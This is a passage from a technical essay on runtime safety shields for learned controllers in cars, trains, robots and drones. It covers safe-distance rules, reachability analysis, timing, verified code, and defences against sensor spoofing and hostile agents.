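A cut-in shows how the rules work together. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when one moves in 15 metres ahead of the other and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The gap is less than half the safe distance, through no fault of the rear car. If the rear car uses its full response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², the minimum response to an unsafe gap, it hits the front car with a difference in speed of about 12 m/s. If it brakes at 8 m/s² after the same delay, it stops about 2 metres short. The fifth rule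 requires this harder braking.

Human drivers do not always follow the model. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that they do, but still uses the model's rules to decide who is responsible for a simulated accident. Deciding responsibility can also be difficult. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes that blame depends on when the gap became dangerous, and that two cars may identify different moments when information arrives late.

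A more serious weakness is that the proof depends on the choice of numbers and fails if the leader brakes harder than the assumed limit, c. Setting c to 6 m/s² instead of 8 shrinks the safe distance in the example to about 32 metres, and a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² can then cause a crash. If c is infinite, the car must treat every moving car ahead as stationary and keep 65.4 metres away, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow.

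*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, excludes freak events such as a comet that hits the leading car and stops it at once. But a leading car that runs into a stationary lorry stops almost as abruptly, and this does happen on motorways. The leading car may hide the lorry from the follower's sensors. Leaving enough room for this case would mean adding back most of the 25 metres that the formula subtracts from the gap for the leader's braking distance.

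The safe distance also depends on the response time. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider cars that hand over part of their computing to a remote server, which adds radio delays. In their example, increasing the response time from 0.5 to 1 second raises the safe distance from 40.4 to 56.5 metres. When the gap becomes too small for the remote response time, the car gets its own planner ready. It switches back to that planner once the gap is also too small for the local response time plus the time needed to switch.

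Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that any driver must make assumptions about others, and that regulators should set the values openly. The values could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads. In 2022 the IEEE, an engineering association, issued a standard on the assumptions in such safety models. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites the standard and several studies that use recorded traffic to examine the parameters. Recordings can show how hard drivers usually brake, but any assumed value below the physical limit leaves some chance that the car ahead will brake harder.

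### Every place another car could reach

If a car ahead stays in its lane, the worst thing it can do is brake hard. Once cars can change lanes, no single manoeuvre is always the worst, because whether moving left or right is more dangerous depends on where the shielded car is going. A shield can instead calculate the other car's *reachable set*, which contains every place that car could be at a given time, and keep its own car out of that set at that time.

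If a car can accelerate at up to 11.5 m/s² in any direction, then after t seconds it is within 5.75t² metres of where it would have been at constant velocity. That radius is 5.75 metres after one second and 23 metres after two, so a two-second prediction based on physics alone would cover every lane of a motorway.

Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, shrink the sets by assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules. They remove places a driver could reach only by reversing, going well over the speed limit or entering a forbidden lane. They also assume that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the shielded car. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the program relaxes or drops the corresponding assumption until the violation ends. The resulting guarantee is *legal safety*, meaning the car causes no accident as long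 as others obey the law.

The shield plans two seconds ahead. It calculates the reachable sets of the other cars and finds the trajectory closest to the agent's proposal that avoids them all. The trajectory must also end at a safe distance from the surrounding cars, so that the agent's car can still brake safely afterwards. In one example, the reachable set included a lane change one second later that a simpler method missed because it expected every car ahead to brake in its own lane.

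### Shielded driving in recorded and simulated traffic

Wang and Althoff tested the shield on drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They turned the recordings into 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds and replaced one vehicle in each with the simulated car. During training, the shielded agent never caused a collision or left the road, and it learned much faster than an unshielded one.

In an earlier test, the shield had to correct random actions in all the scenarios. Collisions caused by other vehicles ended 11.51 per cent of the runs. This figure overstates the danger, because the recorded cars could not react to the simulated one. In about 18 per cent of the scenarios, the shield found no safe trajectory even at the start. This version was also too slow for a real car, because it took 473 milliseconds per decision on average and the car was meant to replan every 400.

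Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, had used a simpler shield on 3,000 scenarios from the same recordings. Wang also ran tests in a traffic simulator whose cars do react, and tests in which the trained agents drove without the shield. One of the agents had been penalized during training whenever the shield corrected it.

| Agent | Collisions, recorded traffic | Reached goal | Collisions, reacting traffic | Reached goal |
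|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shielded | 3.1% | 83.4% | 0.9% | 88.0% |
| Shielded | 0% | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Shielded, with penalty | 0% | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% |
| Shielded in training only | 29.3% | 47.7% | 4.5% | 35.3% |
| Shielded in training only, with penalty | 4.3% | 90.0% | 0.8% | 81.8% |

The shield prevented all collisions, but in reacting traffic the agent reached its goal much less often. Training with the penalty recovered most of that loss. The last two rows give direct evidence of what happens when a shield is removed, which the studies of training lacked. Without its shield, the agent trained without a penalty crashed almost ten times as often in recorded traffic as an agent that had never had a shield. The agent trained with the penalty did about as well as the agent that had never had a shield.

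These results depend on favourable assumptions about braking. Wang sets the reaction time to zero and assumes that both cars brake equally well, so the safe distance at equal speeds is zero. Wang and Althoff's values, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 11.5 m/s² for both cars, give a safe distance of 6 metres at 20 m/s. The earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires 40.4 metres at the same speed. The absence of collisions therefore does not show that a real car could safely follow another so closely.

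Yan and colleagues tested what happens when other drivers break the rules. Their agent can speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane, and a table excludes actions that are unsafe given the distances to four neighbouring cars. In normal traffic on a simulated three-lane road, the agent had no collisions and averaged 7.34 m/s. When cars in the next lane sometimes cut in at close range, it crashed in 13.4 per cent of episodes and averaged 6.69 m/s. Both averages are far below real motorway speeds.

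The table itself may be part of the problem. If the cars in front and behind are both too close and no lane change is safe, it only allows the car to hold its current speed. The shield therefore has no stopping manoeuvre to fall back on when a forced lane change makes one most necessary. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require the car to brake, and would make the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance.

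### Stopping before contact with people

People on foot have no lanes and can change direction almost at once. Shields for robots near people therefore often assume only a maximum speed and settle for the passive safety described earlier, with the robot at rest before any contact. If a robot moves at v, reacts in τ seconds and brakes at b, a person approaching at w must be at least

vτ + v²/2b + w(τ + v/b)

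away. For a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², the first two terms come to 0.35 metres. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the last term adds 0.96 metres, so nearly three quarters of the distance allows for the person's movement.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove this kind of safety for robots that steer and accelerate. The proofs allow for obstacles that move in any way up to a known speed and for bounded errors in sensors and motors. A passively safe robot can still stop right in front of someone who cannot avoid it, so the researchers also prove *passive friendly safety*, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop.

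For the stronger promise, the shield also needs figures for how quickly others react and how hard they can brake. If a forklift truck drives at 3 m/s, its driver takes a second to react, and it brakes at 2 m/s², the robot must leave another 5.25 metres between its own stopping place and the truck. A further version, *passive orientation safety*, is for robots whose sensors do not cover every direction. Such a robot is responsible for collisions at its front and sides, for example, but not for those from behind.

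Stopping before contact need not reduce performance much. Römer and colleagues' robot arm, described earlier, followed a similar rule near a person's hand in every real-world test and succeeded about as often as it did without a shield. But that was a table-top task, and the person soon moved away. In a busy corridor, where somebody is nearly always within reach, the same rule could keep a robot stopped for most of the day. The robot could move more if it predicted that people would probably step aside, but the safety guarantee would then depend on how they behave.

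### Drones with poor satellite positioning

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, studied how a shield should account for possible errors in its position data. Buildings can block or reflect satellite signals, and a reflected signal can make a drone's measured position wrong by tens of metres. In their simulation, about 65 delivery drones per episode flew along crossing and merging routes. Once a second, each drone's agent chose whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The agents had learned to do this with accurate positions. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near-collision.

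The researchers then added errors of up to 60 metres in each horizontal direction and 2 m/s in speed, choosing those that best hid the danger by making drones appear further apart than they were. They compared two filters, which both start by finding the most dangerous arrangement of drones that fits the reported positions. The *action filter* applies a control barrier function to this arrangement and overrides the agent if necessary. The *observation filter* gives the agent this arrangement as its input and leaves the decision to the agent.

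The action filter made almost no difference to the number of near-collisions. On its most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every decision when the errors were small but still didn't improve safety. The observation filter worked much better. The table shows the average number of near-collisions per episode when this filter allowed for position errors of up to 42 metres.

| Largest position error (m) | No filter | Observation filter |
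|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all the error levels tested, the near-collision rate fell from 0.24 to 0.02. With accurate positions, however, the filter raised the rate from 0.02 to 0.08, because the agents reacted to dangers that did not exist. With 100 episodes per setting, that is about 8 near-collisions instead of 2. The filter can also make the drones slow down more often, and Zongo and Wei did not measure how much flight time this adds.

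They attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier function covers only the next second, whereas the agents had learned to resolve conflicts over many seconds, and overriding single actions disrupted this. The filter's prediction also changes only the drone's own speed, although all the other drones choose new speeds every second. The drones had to stay on their routes at 7.5 m/s or faster, so they had no stopping manoeuvre to fall back on. The result is therefore weak evidence about shields that have a proved backup controller.

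Zongo and Wei note that only the action filter can offer a guarantee that does not depend on the agent. The observation filter is safe only if the agent responds well to the filtered observations, and an untrained agent would gain nothing from it. A designer could combine the two by giving the agent cautious observations and still checking its action against a backup. Both filters also assume that the drones' headings are correct. Heading errors could make a head-on approach look like a crossing, and an attacker might cause such errors.

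### When perception fails

A safety proof based on positions is only as reliable as the perception that supplies them. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the shield read the positions of other cars directly from the simulator. Wang and Althoff allowed for an error of 10 centimetres in the car's own position and took the other cars from recordings. These experiments test assumptions about how cars move, but they do not show that a car's own sensors would have detected the others in time. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* did use images, but describes absolute safety with untrusted perception as "epistemologically challenging".

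One reply is that the proof at least defines what perception has to achieve. It must find everything relevant within a certain range, locate it to within a certain error and do so within a certain time. Engineers can measure all three on recorded data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this makes sensing easier to test than driving decisions, because other road users react to what a car does, but its actions have little effect on how well its sensors work. Engineers can rerun the same recordings after changing the perception software.

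Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also propose that at least two independent systems, such as cameras and radar, should be able to detect every object. They aim for less than one fatal error in a billion hours and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to check this, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If each of two systems dangerously misses an object in one hour out of 32,000, and the misses are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

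Independence is hard to establish, though. If 1 per cent of one system's misses had a cause that also made the other miss, such as heavy snow, joint failures would be about 300 times as frequent as if the two failed independently. Engineers would have to look for such causes directly, because 100,000 hours of ordinary driving might contain none.

The shield can also solve an easier problem than the agent, because it can stop for an object without recognising it. It can treat all space as occupied until its sensors confirm that the space is free. An object unlike anything in the training images then still causes a stop. This also causes false alarms, since steam or a drifting plastic bag would stop the car too, and braking hard in fast traffic is itself dangerous.

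Runtime monitors like those for weak brakes, which Mitsch and colleagues also recommend for robots, can detect when a car has left its predicted area. The shield can then assume less about what that driver will do. But if the sensors have missed a pedestrian completely, a monitor has nothing to compare.

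## Delays, software faults and attacks on the shield

A shield is itself a computer program, so the stopping guarantee depends on that program working correctly. It has to finish each check on time, and its code has to carry out the rule that engineers proved safe. Its command must also reach the brakes even if the agent's computer has failed. Ordinary faults can break any of these conditions, and an attacker can try to break them.

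### When a check finishes late

In the train model of Feng and colleagues, each control cycle lasts at most T seconds. The theorem does not apply if the train's next command comes later. Suppose the example train is running at 20 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and has 230.4 metres left, just enough to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² for one second and then brake to a stop. If the next command comes half a second late and the train keeps accelerating until then, it needs 245.8 metres in total and overruns by about 15 metres.

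Even a check that runs on time takes some time, and the train keeps moving meanwhile. If each command takes effect 0.2 seconds after the measurement, the shield has to allow for 1.2 seconds of acceleration instead of one. The train then needs about 236.5 metres of track ahead before it may accelerate. Engineers can include this delay in the formula if they know its upper limit.

The shield can guard against a check that never finishes by approving each action together with the stop that would follow it, and storing both. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019), a robot has a fixed time to choose its next trajectory while it follows the current one. Every trajectory has a moving phase as long as the planning time, then a braking phase and a stopped phase. If the robot finds a new trajectory in time, it switches before the braking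 begins. Otherwise it brakes as planned and stays stopped until it finds one.

For the train, the stored plan would be "accelerate for one second, then brake fully". A timer would start the braking unless a newly checked command had arrived. A slow or crashed computer would then make the trip longer, but the train would still stop within its 230.4 metres. The timer and the stored plan have to be on hardware that keeps working when the main computer fails.

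*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses the same rule for cars. If the planner cannot verify its intended trajectory, it shifts the acceleration step by step towards the stored stop until it finds a trajectory it can verify. A gentle stored stop is more comfortable but takes longer, so the planner must predict other vehicles' movements further ahead and becomes more cautious. A hard stop avoids this, but passengers feel it whenever a check fails.

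The program that generates the stopping plan does not have to be reliable if a verifier checks the plan. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour supplies a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one, and a verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory avoids everywhere other road users could reach.

An emergency command is safe only if the proof covers it. The cruise-control filter of Zhou and colleagues brakes fully when its solver fails or the solution does not pass a final check, but they warn that full braking is not guaranteed to preserve the conditions of their theorem. The filter maintains a time headway, and a car closing on a slower one may violate it for a while even under full braking. In one analysis, the filter used this fallback in about 1.4 per cent of 90,000 steps. The train's rule doesn't have this problem, because full braking always preserves the stopping-distance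 margin.

### How long checks take

The train's check needs only a few arithmetic operations, but finding the nearest permitted command for a more complicated machine takes longer. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) compares a formula with a general solver for quadratic programs in a simulation with two obstacles. *Design and Experimental Validation of Closed-Form CBF-Based Safe Control for Stewart Platform* (2025) makes a similar comparison on real hardware, a platform with six adjustable legs that move and tilt it.

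| Method and test | Average time (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, simulated obstacles | 0.017 | 3.8 |
| Quadratic program, simulated obstacles | 0.66 | 20.1 |
| Formula, real platform | – | 2.4 |
| Quadratic program, real platform | – | 13.7 |

A train at 20 m/s covers only 40 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, so any of these methods would be fast enough for it. But a machine that needs a new command 250 times a second has 4 milliseconds per cycle. That deadline has to allow for the slowest case, and in the simulation the longest time was about 30 times the average for the quadratic program and more than 200 times the average for the formula.

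The longest measured time is not a proved limit either. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) reports filter steps that took at most 13 per cent of a 4-millisecond cycle, or about half a millisecond. Such measurements are evidence about the worst case only when combined with a static analysis of how long the code could take on the processor that will run it. The measured times also exclude sensing, communication and actuator response.

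Shields that consider many possible motions can take longer. Zhou and colleagues checked up to eight models of the car in each step. In 95 per cent of steps, their filters finished within 3.1 to 5.7 milliseconds, depending on the version, while the car needed a command only every 100 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff's reachability shield took longer on average than its planning cycle, so it would often have had to fall back on a stored stopping manoeuvre. But Römer and colleagues' filter for a robot arm showed that predicting a whole stop need not be slow.

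A shield can also calculate less often. The filter in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) waits while the barrier rule has plenty of slack, then starts each calculation early enough to finish before the slack runs out. In a spacecraft task, it solved 142 quadratic programs, compared with 2,401 on a fixed schedule, and the smallest safety margin was the same. The filter's safety guarantee also requires a known upper limit on computing time.

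### From the proof to machine code

ModelPlex extracts the shield's check from a proved model, but Platzer points out that the check is a formula about real numbers, which a computer cannot evaluate without error. Rounding could let through an action just beyond the limit. The programmer could also make a mistake in writing the check, or the compiler could introduce one when translating it into processor instructions.

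*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closes these gaps with a chain of proofs. Its program stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity as whole numbers. If the train needs between 229.9 and 230.1 metres to stop and has exactly 230 left, the comparison returns "unknown", which the shield treats as a rejection. The researchers proved that any action that passes this rounded check would also pass the exact one. They wrote the program in CakeML, a language whose compiler is itself proven correct, so the guarantee extends to the machine code.

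Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2026), in *HELIX*, did something similar for a robot that must be at rest before a moving obstacle can reach it. The robot may proceed if its distance from the obstacle is more than

v²/2B + wv/B + (1 + A/B)(AT²/2 + T(v + w)),

where w is the obstacle's maximum speed. With w = 0, this is the train's requirement. The researchers used ordinary floating-point numbers and calculated that rounding could shift the comparison by about 10⁻¹² metres, roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom. They added this amount to the required distance. Their proofs reach as far as LLVM IR, a low-level language that standard compilers turn into machine code, but that last step has no proof yet. The whole system comprises about 80,000 lines of definitions and proofs, of which about 3,400 are specific to this check.

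Rounding is therefore not a serious obstacle for checks of this kind. The remaining assumptions concern what surrounds the code. The theorem of Bohrer and colleagues assumes that:

- the sensor drivers report the true values and the actuator drivers carry out the commands
- the agent cannot write to the shield's memory
- the program does not run out of memory
- each cycle ends within the time limit.

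The shield monitors whether each cycle finishes within its time limit. If a cycle takes too long, the shield can only raise an alarm and hand control to recovery code that no proof covers.

The researchers tested the result on a small wheeled robot that drove towards an obstacle at up to 25 centimetres per second. One controller deliberately sped up close to the obstacle. The shield took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 centimetres from it. Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of the software that read the distance sensor. The proofs covered everything from the equations of motion to the processor's instructions, but the robot still depended on this sensor, which detected about 94 per cent of obstacles in typical indoor conditions.

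### What the shield and the agent must not share

A shield that has been proved correct is no help if the fault that makes the agent misbehave also disables the shield. If the agent and the shield run on one computer, a crash or power failure can stop both, and an agent that keeps the processor busy can delay the shield's check. If they share an estimate of the train's position, an error in that estimate can lead the agent to accelerate and the shield to allow it.

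Engineers can remove part of this risk with a brake that comes on unless it keeps receiving power and a regular signal from the shield. A failed computer or a cut cable then stops the train, much as a power failure did on the New York subway. This works only for machines that can stop safely without power, which excludes flying drones and standing humanoids.

Hobbs and colleagues list a regular signal of this kind, called a *heartbeat*, among the usual checks on a shield's components, along with rejecting data outside a reasonable range. A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but not that its results are correct. Periodic tests help only if they use the same parts as the real command, and the sander test at Talerddig did not.

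A shield can also do harm by acting on bad data. If an F-16's inertial navigation failed, its ground-collision avoidance system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. The requirements therefore forbid automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. This makes sense with a pilot on board, who can take over when the shield switches off. If a learned agent is the only driver, nobody can take over, so the shield should instead carry out the last stopping plan it checked with good data.

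Standards for safety-critical systems can accommodate this division between a trusted shield and an untrusted agent. Hobbs and colleagues link ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, to an approach that concentrates verification on the monitor, the backup controller and the switch between them. The aim is to certify aircraft whose main controller could not meet current standards on its own.

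The ISO 26262 standard for cars grades safety requirements by risk, and its strictest grade is ASIL D. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes an ASIL D supervisor for the motion planner of a self-driving race car, because the planner cannot meet the standard and would need to be verified again after each of its frequent updates. The supervisor's inputs need the same scrutiny, because if it takes the positions of other cars from uncertified perception software, a fault in that software can cause errors in both the planner and the supervisor.

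### A hostile agent and a deceived shield

The stopping theorem covers every action the agent could propose, so it still holds when an attacker controls the agent. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) models the problem as a game between two players, Angel and Demon. Demon proposes the actions and decides how long each cycle lasts, up to T. Angel must keep enough braking distance, and can do so with the check and the fallback whatever Demon chooses. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes how the same kind of check can supervise a neural network as a black box. An attacker who retrains the network or confuses it with altered images therefore cannot make the train overrun, as long as the shield does not rely on the same images.

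A hostile agent can still do damage while obeying the shield. It can refuse to move, wear out the brakes or stop the machine wherever the shield allows. It could also search for mistakes in the shield and use them, including ones an ordinary agent might never come across, such as the low-speed gap in the check published by Feng and colleagues.

Guarantees based on averages are weaker against a hostile agent, because it can wait for a slippery downhill stretch and force an emergency stop there.

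An attacker who can alter the shield's data or its connection to the brakes does not need the agent. Suppose the train, travelling at 20 m/s, actually needs 200 metres to stop, and the shield orders full braking at the last moment it calculates to be safe.

| Manipulation | Track left when the brakes come on (m) | Overrun (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported position is 50 metres too far back | 150 | 50 |
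| Reported speed is 18 m/s | 162 | 38 |
| Stored braking rate is 1.25 m/s² | 160 | 40 |
| Brake command arrives 2 seconds late | 160 | 40 |

Digital signatures can reveal changes to the stored braking rate, and a brake that comes on when its signal stops can limit the effect of a blocked command. Neither measure helps if the attacker deceives the sensor, for example with a false satellite signal. The attacker might also hide a real obstacle or fake one.

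The simplest defence is a wider margin. Cautious position data greatly reduced near-collisions among Zongo and Wei's simulated drones, even though the errors were chosen to hide danger. However, a margin protects only against errors up to its own size, and it restricts the agent even when there is no attack. With a 50-metre margin, the example train would halt 50 metres short at every stop.

Plausibility checks compare each measurement with physically possible motion. A train moving forwards at 20 m/s cannot be 50 metres further back a second later, so a check would catch a sudden jump of that size. It might not catch an error that grows by half a metre per second, which also reaches 50 metres after 100 seconds. Comparing the position with an independent measurement, such as a count of wheel turns, would reveal the drift unless the wheels were slipping.

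Bohrer and colleagues tested a plausibility check in simulation. The robot stayed safe and the check raised no alarm when the disturbances to its distance readings were small. If the disturbances were large or an obstacle deliberately moved towards the robot, the check raised an alarm and the robot tried to stop. The proof no longer guaranteed that stopping would keep the robot safe, because the measurements did not fit the proof's model.

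### Braking when the data are doubtful

When sensors disagree, the shield needs a rule for whether to brake. Suppose each sensor misses one real obstacle in 1,000 and reports a false obstacle on one clear stretch of road in 1,000. If the sensors' errors are independent, three possible rules compare as follows:

| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Real obstacles missed | Needless braking | Sensors to deceive to hide an obstacle | Sensors to deceive to force a stop |
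|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million | 1 | 2 |
| At least two of three sensors | 3 in a million | 3 in a million | 2 | 2 |

With two sensors, any rule for combining their readings that makes it harder for an attacker to hide an obstacle also makes it easier to force a stop. A third sensor helps against both attacks, but only if its errors are independent of the others', and an attacker will look for a deception that works on several sensors at once.

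The acceptable amount of needless braking depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should almost never miss a person in the way, while false alarms matter less because people can usually take the stairs. One pilot indicated that a single needless pull-up by the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The developers counted a recovery as a nuisance unless it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would have been too late.

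A driverless car cannot stop every time a sensor reports something odd, because anyone able to confuse a sensor could then block a road. It also cannot ignore doubtful reports, because it might hit a real obstacle.

Slowing down is often a better response than stopping. Suppose the long-range sensor's readings may be wrong, but independent short-range sensors confirm that the next 30 metres are clear. The car in the earlier sensor-range example could travel at 21.7 m/s with a range of 50 metres, and it can still travel at 16.2 m/s and stop within 30 metres. If it was going faster than that, it has to slow down within space that its sensors had already confirmed was clear, so that earlier confirmation must still be valid. An attacker who can deceive only the long-range sensor can then force the car to slow down but not to stop.
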